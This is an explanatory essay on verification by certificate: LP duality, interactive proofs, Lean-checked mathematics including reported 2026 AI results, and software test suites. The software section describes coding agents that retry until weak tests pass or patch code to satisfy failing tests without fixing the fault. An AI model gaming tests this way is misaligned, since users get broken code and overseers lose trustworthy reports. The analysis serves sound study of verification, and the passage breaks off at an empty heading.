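# How Much Scientific and Economic Work Can Be Checked by Certificate

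## What a checkable certificate is

Verification means deciding whether a piece of work is right. A programmer runs tests, a referee reads a proof, an auditor samples invoices, and an investor has to wait ten years. These methods differ greatly in how much time and work they take and in how reliable they are. Some results come with a certificate, which is extra evidence that lets someone else confirm the result without redoing the work. For other results, the best anyone can do is ask another expert. It now matters in practice how much scientific and economic work can be checked easily and reliably, because AI developers train their systems most easily on work that a machine can score, and because people who give work to those systems need a way to judge what they get back.

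Simple certificates are very old. Someone who says that 221 is not prime can add "13 × 17", and the listener can check this with one multiplication, without knowing how the factors were found. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys computer programs that provide such evidence with every output. Its opening example is a network problem that can be restated as seating guests at two tables so that no two enemies share one. If this is possible, the certificate is the seating plan. If it is impossible, the certificate is a ring of an odd number of guests, each an enemy of the next. Neighbours in the ring must sit at different tables, so the tables must alternate all the way round, which cannot happen with an odd number of guests. The host can check the certificate by following this argument, without knowing how the program found the ring or understanding the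 harder theorem that every impossible guest list contains one.

### Soundness, completeness and cost

A verifier is the procedure that accepts or rejects a result, with or without a certificate. Let *x* be the problem, *y* the answer and *w* the certificate. The verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong *y*, whatever *w* it is given. It is complete if, for every right *y*, at least one *w* leads it to accept. A wrong result that passes is a false acceptance, and a right result that fails is a false rejection. Completeness only needs one good certificate to exist for each right answer. Soundness is much more demanding because it covers every possible certificate, including any that someone with plenty of time to cheat might construct.

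Casting out nines, an old schoolroom check on multiplication, is complete but not sound, because it accepts every correct product but also some wrong ones. The pupil replaces each factor with the sum of its digits, repeating until one digit remains, then multiplies the results and reduces that product the same way. An answer passes if it reduces to the same digit. For 17 × 13, this gives 8 × 4 = 32, which reduces to 5. The correct product, 221, also reduces to 5, but so does 212, which has two digits swapped.

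Computer scientists often accept soundness with a small, known chance of error. In an interactive proof, the verifier puts randomly chosen questions to a prover, the party that claims the result. Thaler, in *A Crash Course on Fast Interactive Proofs*, says the verifier must catch a lying prover with high probability, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) describes six families of tasks whose verifiers accept a false claim with probability below 2⁻²³, or about one in eight million. Five of the six never reject an honest proof of a true claim, and the sixth does so less than once in ten billion times. These probabilities come from the verifier's own random choices, so the limits on error hold however clever the prover is. A human reviewer who is right 95 per cent of the time doesn't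 offer the same protection, because the errors may all fall on one kind of claim, which a cheat can find and exploit.

Checking cost is the time, money and expertise needed to use the verifier once, plus a share of what was needed to build it. Making the certificate also takes resources. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* points out that early interactive proofs required so much computation from the prover that they were of limited practical use. Some work may have no short certificate. Notes for an MIT cryptography course, *lecture 17*, give the standard belief that not every long computation has a proof much shorter than itself. Much more work can be checked if the verifier can ask questions. *iSMC* (2026), which describes a tool for checking system designs, relies on the theorem that an interactive proof exists for every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount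 of memory, however long it takes.

McConnell and colleagues know of more than a hundred algorithms that certify their own outputs. They also prove that any program already proved correct can be made to certify its answers, in a weak sense, with little loss of speed. They admit that this construction is artificial and that finding a natural certificate for a new problem still takes ingenuity.

### A worked example

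A linear programme is the problem of maximising one weighted sum while keeping other weighted sums within fixed limits. Production plans and delivery schedules often take this form. The numbers here come from Conitzer's course handout *Lecture notes 4* and are for a painter who sells landscapes and portraits and has a limited stock of three paints.

| | Per landscape | Per portrait | In stock |
|---|---|---|---|
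| Blue | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| Green | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Red | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Price | 3 | 2 | |

Suppose a piece of software recommends three landscapes and two portraits, for a revenue of 13, and reports that this is the best possible plan. The painter can easily confirm that the plan is feasible, since it uses 16 units of blue, 7 of green and 5 of red. But the painter can't rule out a plan that earns 14 by trying every other plan, because a linear programme allows fractions of a canvas, so there are infinitely many of them.

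The certificate is three numbers, one weight for each paint: ½ for blue, 0 for green, and 1 for red. The painter multiplies each paint limit by its weight and adds the results. L stands for landscapes and P for portraits.

- Half the blue limit: 2L + P ≤ 8
- The red limit: L + P ≤ 5
- Their sum: 3L + 2P ≤ 13

The left side of the last line is the revenue, so no plan that stays within the stock can earn more than 13. The recommended plan earns 13, so it is optimal.

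The weights (*b*, *g*, *r*) cannot be negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. The combined amounts must also at least match the prices, so 4*b* + *g* + *r* ≥ 3 for landscapes and 2*b* + 2*g* + *r* ≥ 2 for portraits. Any weights that meet these conditions give a true ceiling on revenue of 16*b* + 8*g* + 5*r*, a fact called weak duality. Finding the lowest such ceiling is itself a linear programme, called the dual of the original. The lowest ceiling equals the highest revenue whenever a best plan exists, by a deeper theorem called strong duality.

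Weak duality makes the check sound, and strong duality makes it complete. Suppose the software recommends four landscapes and no portraits, for a revenue of 12, and claims this is optimal. The plan is feasible, so the checker turns to the weights. Weights of 0, 0 and 2.4 give a ceiling of 5 × 2.4 = 12, which matches the revenue, but the combined landscape amount is then 2.4, below the price of 3, so the checker rejects the certificate. No other weights would pass, because valid weights with a ceiling of 12 would prove that no plan earns more than 12, and the painter has a feasible plan that does. The checker can also reject an optimal plan if its weights are wrong. If the software sends the optimal plan with weights of 0, 0 and 3, the ceiling is 15, which is above the plan's revenue, and the painter should ask for a better certificate.

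Weinberg (2025), in *COS 330*, sets a similar puzzle about a smoothie seller whose best plan leaves one banana unused. Five times the limit on oranges plus twice the limit on strawberries gives an upper bound of 27 on profit. The plan earns 27, so using the banana could not increase profit, even though the leftover banana would look like waste to most people who inspected the plan by eye.

Real solvers use fast, rounded arithmetic, so the two totals seldom agree to the last digit. McConnell and colleagues describe the remedy, in which the solver also reports which constraints determine the solution. The checker then uses that report to recompute both totals in exact fractions, a slower form of arithmetic that is needed only for the check.

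When the answer must be in whole numbers, dual weights still give a valid ceiling, as Conitzer explains, but the best plan may fall short of it. McConnell and colleagues show a small travelling-salesman problem (find the shortest round trip through a set of points) in which the best tour has length 10 and the dual certificate proves only that no tour is shorter than 9. The certificate therefore shows that the tour is at most 1 too long, which is enough for many business purposes but doesn't prove that the tour is the best.

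A certificate of this sort doesn't show that the table is accurate. If the painter has 12 units of blue instead of 16, the proof is still valid, but the plan is useless. The table is the specification, the precise statement of what counts as right, and the verifier doesn't check it.

### Six kinds of check

Most work has no check as good as dual weights. The checks people use fall roughly into six kinds, ranked here by how hard it is for a wrong result to pass.

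1. Formal proof, in which a small program checks every step from a precise specification, is sound relative to that specification, costs a lot to write and little to check, and usually takes seconds or minutes to run.
2. Exact comparison with a known answer is sound about the answer if the key is right, costs almost nothing per use, and is instantaneous.
3. Finite tests are unsound, because a result can pass them all and fail on the next input, but they are cheap once somebody has written them and run in seconds to hours.
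4. Measurement is sound only within the instrument's error and only if the quantity measured is the one that matters, with a cost that runs from pennies to the price of a clinical trial and a wait of minutes to years.
5. A delayed outcome is sound in the end about what happened, though much less so about whether the work was good, and it costs months or decades of waiting plus whatever was at stake meanwhile.
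6. Expert judgement is unsound, costs a professional's hourly rate, and takes minutes to weeks.

Dual weights belong with formal proof because they prove something about a single case. The ranking is not by speed, since an expert's opinion arrives long before most outcomes do, and many jobs combine several kinds. The line between outcome and judgement is also debatable. An investment that did well may have been foolish, and a good expert can sometimes see that when it doesn't show in the accounts.

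Exact comparison ranks high because someone already knows the answer, which gives it a slightly unfair advantage. It is excellent for examinations and training but nearly useless for open questions, which have no answer key. It also doesn't check reasoning, so a pupil who guesses among four options is marked correct a quarter of the time.

At the bottom of the list, the verifier can be unreliable as well as the evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly, which a tired professional may not do. Replacing the person with a language model doesn't remove the problem. In the experiments of *Trust but Verify* (2026), one language model questioned another and then accepted or rejected its answer. A model acting as verifier can reject good arguments and accept flawed ones when the subject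 is near the limit of its own knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, the difference in accuracy between accepted and rejected answers nearly disappeared, and the verdicts were little better than chance.

### Three meanings of "verifiable"

People use the word "verifiable" for at least three different things. An AI developer usually means that an automatic check can score attempts well enough to train on, as in "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". A buyer means that she can check the work for much less than she paid for it. A cryptographer means soundness, which requires that wrong work fail the check no matter how able its producer is or how hard the producer tries to pass. Self-proving models, which must prove each answer to a fixed verifier, are meant to meet the cryptographer's standard.

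The painter's certificate satisfies all three, but most things don't. A large set of automatic tests for a programming exercise may be fine for training, but a wrong program can still pass them. A customer can easily judge a restaurant meal, but no machine can score a thousand attempts at it overnight, and a pleasant taste isn't evidence that the kitchen is clean.

People often treat evidence for one sense as evidence for another, and the step from training to soundness is the riskiest. Suppose a reviewer catches every fault except one, which appears in 2 per cent of honest submissions. If the producer discovers this blind spot and can benefit from exploiting it, the fault could appear in every submission. The 2 per cent error rate, though accurate when measured, would not predict how often the reviewer then lets errors through.

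### Wei's law and Karpathy's criteria

The best-known statement about verifiability concerns the training sense. In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He added a bolder prediction, that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. By "verifiable" Wei means that a task has five properties:

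1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many checks can run at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict correlates as tightly as possible with the real quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from better to worse.

Wei's reason is that a neural network learns most when it can take many steps with a strong signal at each. He also stresses that people can make a task more verifiable by doing some of the work in advance. A competition problem is trivial to mark with an answer key, and a program that is tedious to check becomes quick to check once someone has written tests with ample coverage. Someone still has to write the key or the tests, so whether this saves work overall depends on how many times they are used.

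The list does not include soundness. Low noise means that a check's results correlate with quality, and a check can correlate well across ordinary attempts but still accept a bad attempt of an unusual kind. The five properties also don't guarantee that anyone will know when a problem is finished. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidate solutions and keeps the ones that score well, and his sample problem is to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of unit size. Simple geometry confirms that a packing is valid and how large it is, so the computer can rank attempts. The score does not show that a packing is the smallest, which would take something like the painter's dual weights.

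The evidence for the law is only suggestive. Wei points out that most benchmarks proposed in AI are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. He also remarks that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens the first point as evidence, because it leaves hardly any popular, hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. "Proportional" is not meant literally, since nobody has put verifiability on a numerical scale.

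Andrej Karpathy reaches a similar view in *Verifiability* by looking at the history of computing. He argues that in the 1980s the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job was whether someone could write down the procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. With neural networks, the best predictor is whether the machine can practise the task. Practice requires an environment that is resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automatic process scores each attempt). Where these conditions fail, Karpathy expects progress to depend on imitation or on skills that happen to carry over from other tasks. He attributes the uneven abilities of language models to this difference between tasks.

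Resettability is a useful addition to Wei's five, because a central bank can't rerun last year with another interest rate, however well it measures inflation. But Karpathy drops objective truth. Alongside mathematics and code, he lists the amount of time people spend watching videos. A computer can measure and reward viewing time, although there is no right answer to check it against. Karpathy's term therefore covers anything with a score, whether or not the score has much to do with correctness.

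### Is checking easier than doing?

Some of Wei's examples are exceptions to the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but testing whether it benefits the general population would take years.

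John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that the general claim that checking is easier than doing rests on a biased sample of problems. People who believe it often have in mind the problems that computer scientists call NP, which are roughly those whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most experts think that some of these are very hard to solve, which makes checking look easier than doing. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't support the claim for problems in general. Wentworth's counterexample is writing a computer program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one in a single line, but no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it will stop.

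Commenters on his argument replied that this compares two different jobs. The person who writes the program picks one case, which can be an obvious one, while the verifier in the counterexample has to handle every program that anyone might submit. In ordinary life the verifier can refuse unclear cases. One commenter gave the example of a customer who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches high. If the pile that arrives is 6.0000001 inches, nobody needs a better ruler, because the customer can ask for more sand. A customer who can't tell whether a program stops can likewise send it back and ask for a plainer one.

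Wentworth answered that the difficulty arises exactly when somebody is trying to fool the verifier, because the verifier then does have to handle whatever arrives. He suggested that reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every mistake. The commenter replied that delegation works without catching everything, as long as cheats run a real risk of being caught, and that a security hole is usually easy to recognise once someone points it out. The commenter had found this to be true of entries in a contest for deceptively written code. Wentworth thought that was weak evidence, because if there were flaws that people could not recognise even when shown them, people would mostly fail to notice that such flaws exist.

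Both sides have a point, and much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear whether the producer must supply a certificate. One commenter's example was a number made by multiplying two large primes. Making one is easy. Confirming that a given number has this form generally means factoring it, which may be hopeless. But the person who made the number knows the two primes and can hand them over, and after that the check is quick. The same trick helps with programs that stop: the author can state the number of steps, and the verifier runs the program that far and looks. (If the number is astronomical, the verifier is no better off.)

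Some claims are much easier to certify than others. *Certifying Model Checkers* (2001) concerns software that tests whether a program has some desired property. When the property fails, most such tools produce an example run that shows the failure, a "certificate of badness" that anyone can replay. When the property holds, they traditionally produce nothing, but the paper shows that a tool can generate a proof in that case too, with some extra effort. The optimistic reply to Wentworth is weakest for claims that a property holds. A security hole is easy to confirm, but a buyer wants to know that there are no holes, and finding and fixing them one at a time never quite establishes that.

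Theory only partly supports the idea that checking is easier than finding. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove that when the list of possible statements about a program is finite, a method for checking statements that someone else supplies yields a method for finding true ones, and vice versa. A checker can find the true statements by testing every statement on the list. The result covers what is possible in principle but not how much work each task takes, which is usually what a buyer cares about.

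A verifier who rejects whatever is hard to check, such as a program that isn't obviously fine or a proof that isn't spelled out, will accept fewer wrong results but will also reject right ones whose authors couldn't make them easy to check. Such rejections hardly matter for sand, because another pile is easy to get, but they may matter a great deal for a correct medical hunch or an unusual design, which may have no plainer version.

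## Mathematics: proofs that a machine can check

With enough patience, anyone can break a correct proof into smaller steps until nothing is left to interpret, so mathematicians can require every step to be spelled out and lose little by it. A proof assistant is software for writing and checking proofs in this form. Most recent work uses one called Lean.

The obstacle to checking long proofs used to be the patience it took. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives the example of Harald Helfgott, who claimed in 2013 to have proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems. Helfgott believed he had fixed them, but by then the argument was more than 500 pages long, which is a lot to check by eye. It passed a formal check in November 2026.

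### From statement to check

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. An author who wants Lean to check it begins with a formal statement:

```
theorem sum_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k)
    (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n
```

The symbol ∃ means "there is". The first line introduces two whole numbers, the next two lines assume that each is twice some whole number, and the last line is the conclusion.

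To write the formal proof, the author next has to produce a suitable *n*, and *k* + *m* works. Substituting the two assumptions turns *a* + *b* into 2*k* + 2*m*, which equals 2(*k* + *m*) by the distributive law. Lean's library contains a proof of that law, so the author only has to cite it.

People rarely write every step themselves. They give short commands, which programs called tactics expand into a complete proof. Bugs in a tactic, or frequent mistakes by an AI model that writes the commands, matter little because a small program called the kernel then checks the expanded proof. The kernel only goes through the steps and confirms that each cited rule gives the next formula. If the author had offered *k* + *m* + 1 as the value of *n*, no rule would turn 2*k* + 2*m* into 2(*k* + *m* + 1), and the kernel would reject the proof.

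The expanded proof is the certificate and the kernel is the verifier. The check is sound relative to the formal statement. It is complete only for provable statements, since some true statements have no proof from the usual axioms.

### What still needs trust

A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, but the kernel is small enough that another team can write its own version and check the same proof with it.

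The axioms behind a Lean proof also need checking, because an author could assume the hard part as an extra axiom. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, and Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", that lets an author leave a gap in a proof and carry on. When OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs in August 2026, Quartz reported that they contained no sorries. That rules out such gaps but not extra axioms, so a careful reader also asks for the list of axioms.

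The formal statement is much harder to deal with. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. These conventions are convenient for programmers, but they can make a formula look right when it means something else. An author can also write assumptions that contradict each other, and then every conclusion follows. *Formal Conjectures*, a library of open problems stated in Lean, asks its contributors to report and repair wrong statements. Such mistakes matter more once machines do the proving. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, reports the first large-scale test of whether AI can solve open problems by searching for Lean proofs. This kind of search can return a proof of a misstated problem, which is often easier to prove than the intended one.

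Still, reading a statement and its definitions is far less work than reading a proof. The August results came with a 249-page manuscript. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) acknowledges that noze had no standing to judge the mathematics but could discuss how OpenAI had guaranteed it.

Work on Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, shows how far this division of labour can go. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars, is to prove that the theory exists in a rigorous sense and has a property called a mass gap. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence part. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five physicists checked that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem, and on 10 November they declared themselves satisfied.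 They added that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page ordinary-language proof.

A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, disputes that the theorem matches the official problem. The official description excludes "weak existence", which roughly means showing that a sequence of approximations has some limit without establishing much about that limit. The post contends that OpenAI proved exactly this. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description, told Mint that the proof was a very important milestone. He may well be right even if the post is right about the prize. Rerunning the kernel wouldn't help settle the dispute, since both sides can accept that the theorem in the Lean file is true.

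### A proof and a paper that differ

A month earlier, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) had announced a solution to another prize problem, with a written paper and a Lean proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and the question is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's system constructed one that breaks down because its velocity becomes infinite in a finite time.

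Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which runs the prizes, was more cautious. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, it said that the problem had "apparently" been solved and that experts still had to examine the proof.

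A team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge then compared the Lean proof with the paper and found that they do not correspond. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code reflects a valid solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

This is probably harmless for the theorem but awkward for its readers. The Lean proof supports the claim that a smooth flow can break down, but it won't reveal a mistake in the 166-page paper's argument, which mathematicians have been trying to learn from.

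### Checking only the answer

Most tests of mathematical ability check only the final answer against a key, without requiring a formal proof or marking the reasoning.

Suppose a pupil is asked for the largest number of points that can be chosen on a three-by-three grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. The pupil tries the corners of a one-by-two rectangle, notices that any three form a triangle with sides 1, 2 and √5, and writes down "4". This is correct, but the pupil hasn't shown that five points are impossible, and would have received the same mark without considering whether they are.

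The answer key may also be wrong. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted them, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026 *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the share with errors as 42 per cent. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. Errors were no more common in the hardest tier (19 of 50 problems) than in the rest (128 of 300).

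After the correction, scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), as one would expect if the old version had often marked right answers as wrong. This suggests that the benchmark had ranked models tolerably well but measured their absolute performance poorly. The vetting failed because an answer key comes from someone's informal derivation, which is slow to check when a problem takes days to solve.

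### The 722 manuscripts

An ordinary written proof falls between a bare answer and a Lean proof. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) is OpenAI's note on its attempts at a set of research problems. The company acknowledged there that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review, and eight months later it asked for a great deal of that review at once.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The company's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro and "many" of the proofs have Lean versions, but it doesn't give a number.

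Other estimates vary. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives a figure of about 42 per cent of the main results, citing the repository, while Quanta Magazine puts it at about a third of the results. A company representative said that about half were released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. These figures may well measure different things, and OpenAI has promised to keep adding formalisations. By any of them, a large part of the release rests on ordinary written argument.

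OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could have errors, and the first was found within a day. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised fourteen more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the unformalised proofs to have errors, possibly serious ones. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought the company should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

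Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. The number of failures affects how far anyone should trust the unformalised successes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model tries 4,000 problems and truly solves 300, and that a reviewer wrongly passes one failed attempt in a hundred. The reviewer then lets through 37 bad proofs, and about 11 per cent of the published results are wrong. A sound checker such as Lean accepts no bad proofs, so the number of failed attempts doesn't affect how far the proofs it accepts can be trusted.

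### The cost of formalising

The obvious remedy is to formalise everything. The effort this takes has fallen greatly in a short time, though it is hard to say by how much. Thakker (2026), in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, compares Barendregt and Wiedijk's older estimate of 40 hours per textbook page with the 17 hours that OpenAI needed to formalise and verify its Navier–Stokes proof, and calls this a fall of roughly four orders of magnitude.

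At 40 hours a page, a 166-page paper would take 6,640 hours, or more than three years of one person's work. That is about 400 times as long as 17 hours, not 10,000 times. A research paper is denser than a textbook, so the old method might have taken longer. The comparison is also between human labour and elapsed time. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that around 10,000 AI agents worked on the equations at once. If only a tenth of them worked on the formalisation for all 17 hours, they spent 17,000 agent-hours on it. An agent-hour is presumably much cheaper than a mathematician's hour, but neither source gives the price needed to calculate the saving.

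Successive attempts at the same theorem make a better comparison. In early September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that a swarm of agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing some 13 million lines of code. By November, according to Quanta Magazine, Anthropic could do it in 30 hours, almost nine times faster. Experts accepted the September result, but they had criticised a paper from Meta in May that claimed to formalise 26 textbooks and was full of errors. Someone therefore still needs to check what the code states before a claim of success is accepted.

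Formalisation is now also used to check old work. The start-up Axiom Math says it has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof covers tens of thousands of pages and which no one person had fully understood. It reports finding 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers. If that is right, human referees missed many small errors in this literature but no fatal ones.

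### Results that need no proof assistant

Some mathematical results are easy to check without Lean. For example, the rectangle on the three-by-three grid proves that four points are possible, and anyone can confirm this by measuring. For a hundred points on a larger grid, a computer has to check 161,700 triples, which takes a moment. The squared distances are whole numbers, so the check involves no rounding.

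Google's AlphaEvolve works well on problems like this. A language model writes Python programs, sometimes hundreds of lines long, and the system keeps and varies those whose output scores best. Nobody has to understand the winning program, because the evaluator scores only the object the program constructs. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Terence Tao, Javier Gómez-Serrano and two Google DeepMind researchers gave AlphaEvolve a new problem every day or two for several months.

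As with the packed hexagons, a high score doesn't show that nothing better exists. On the small grid, a computer can check by trying all 126 ways to choose five points. A large grid has too many choices to try, so the mathematician needs a proof.

Some counterexamples also need proof, though a single number that violates a rule about all numbers settles the matter at once. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points can be exactly one unit apart as *n* grows without limit. No computation on one set of points can refute it, so the construction needs a proof that it works for ever larger sets. The Navier–Stokes solution, which is also a counterexample, came with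 166 pages.

Other cases fall in between. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results from the October release, includes the claim that five colours are not enough to colour the plane if points one unit apart must have different colours. A finite set of points could in principle prove this. A computer could easily confirm the distances between the points, but it would need a certificate to confirm that no colouring with five colours works.

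### What no proof checks

Lean can check that a theorem is correct, but not that it is new, interesting or useful. In October 2025 OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The solutions were real but already in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

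Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in formal proof at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the October manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Other mathematicians found some of the questions so specific that they suspected the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had posed them. A machine can produce endless theorems of this sort. For example, it can define a "lucky" prime as one whose digits add up to 7 and keep proving things about lucky primes, and the kernel will check every line. A definition's value depends on what people can do with it later, which may take decades to find out.

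Explanations are scarcer than proofs at the moment. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Gómez-Serrano thought the proof might help the field after serious rewriting. Their colleagues had wanted the problem solved partly because a solution would bring new methods, which might improve models of turbulence, and a proof that nobody can follow doesn't supply those methods. Machines may help with explanation too. Within hours of the Yang–Mills code being released, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into readable documents, though only a reader can judge whether such a document explains anything.

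Mathematicians also have more to read. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25 per cent of mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in August 2026, up from 4 per cent in April. Someone has to decide which of these results deserve attention, and mathematicians decide on grounds that have little to do with rigour. The kernel would check a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists in the same way as a proof of the mass gap, but Witten expects the existence proof to make little difference to how physicists work, since they already trusted the theory. A proof of the mass gap might help to explain why quarks bind together into protons and neutrons, though he guesses that it is still a long way off.

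## Software: test suites as incomplete certificates

Most programmers write tests for their programs instead of proving them correct. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the answer the programmer expects. A test suite is a collection of tests that a computer can run after every change to the code.

### What a pass establishes

Suppose a programmer writes this function to tell leap years from ordinary ones:

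```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The function returns "true" when the year is divisible by four. She tries it on 2023, 2024 and 2025 and gets the right answer each time. But century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, so the function is wrong about 2100. Passing the three tests is necessary for the function to be correct, but not sufficient.

If she only cares about the next 400 years, she can test every one of them, and passing all the tests amounts to a proof for those years. Most programs have too many possible inputs for this. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers, a common size on modern computers, has about 3 × 10³⁸.

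The alternative is to test a random sample of inputs. A program that is wrong on a fraction *e* of inputs passes *n* independent random tests with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The leap-year function is wrong for three years in every 400, so it would pass 100 random tests with probability 0.9925¹⁰⁰, or about 47 per cent. A program that is wrong on one input in a thousand passes 1,000 random tests about 37 per cent of the time, and getting that down to 5 per cent takes about 3,000 tests. In general, reaching 5 per cent takes about 3/*e* tests, so a fault that affects one input in a million needs about three million.

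The formula assumes that the tester draws from the same inputs that users will supply. Programmers mostly choose their tests by hand, which can work much better or much worse. Someone who knows the calendar will try 2100 and find the fault at once. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) examined programs that language models had translated from C into Rust, a newer programming language that prevents many memory errors. The developers of one translated compression program reported that it had passed a million random inputs, each at least ten characters long. No number of tests in that range could have revealed that the translation writes nothing on an empty input, whereas the original writes a final block.

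### What a pass is worth

The formula gives the chance that a wrong program passes, but a buyer wants to know the chance that a program that passed is correct. The second chance also depends on how often the producer fails, as with OpenAI's unformalised proofs. Suppose that correct programs always pass and wrong ones pass 20 per cent of the time.

| Out of 1,000 attempts | Producer right 80% of the time | Producer right 10% of the time |
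|---|---|---|
| Right, and pass | 800 | 100 |
| Wrong, but pass | 40 | 180 |
| Share of passes that are right | 95% | 36% |

Suppose a share *p* of attempts are right, every right attempt passes, and a wrong one passes with probability *f*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a passing attempt is right is *p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)). With the same suite, a passing attempt is therefore less likely to be right on a hard task, where *p* is lower, than on an easy one. A buyer who has learned to trust the suite on easy tasks may not notice that a pass is less reliable on hard ones.

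An incomplete test suite is more likely to let wrong code through when the producer can keep trying. A coding agent is an AI system that edits code, runs tests and tries again without waiting for a person. On a task beyond the agent's ability, every attempt is wrong. If each attempt has an independent 20 per cent chance of passing the tests, at least one of ten attempts will pass 89 per cent of the time, and the agent will submit that one. Real attempts are not independent, and all ten may share a mistake that the tests catch every time.

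But an agent that can read the failure messages can make a program pass the tests without fixing the underlying error. If a test for 2100 fails, the agent can add a line that makes 2100 an ordinary year. The function then passes but is still wrong about 2200. The formula (1 − *e*)ⁿ no longer applies, because it assumes the program was finished before anyone drew the tests.

The usual remedy is to keep some tests back. In Hassnain's survey of 34 C-to-Rust translators, 25 run the program on test inputs while a language model repairs it. Only six of those 25 report results on inputs not used during the repair.

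Testers can estimate *f* by planting bugs in a working program and counting how many the suite catches, a technique called mutation testing. Only one of the 34 translators is reported to have had its check tested on known wrong translations. Hassnain planted bugs to evaluate his own tests, which caught between 20 and 91 per cent of them, depending on the system. In the system with the lowest rate, many of the missed bugs were in code that his inputs never ran. Planted bugs are small, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, so these rates may not apply to the mistakes a language model makes.

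### Wrong patches that pass

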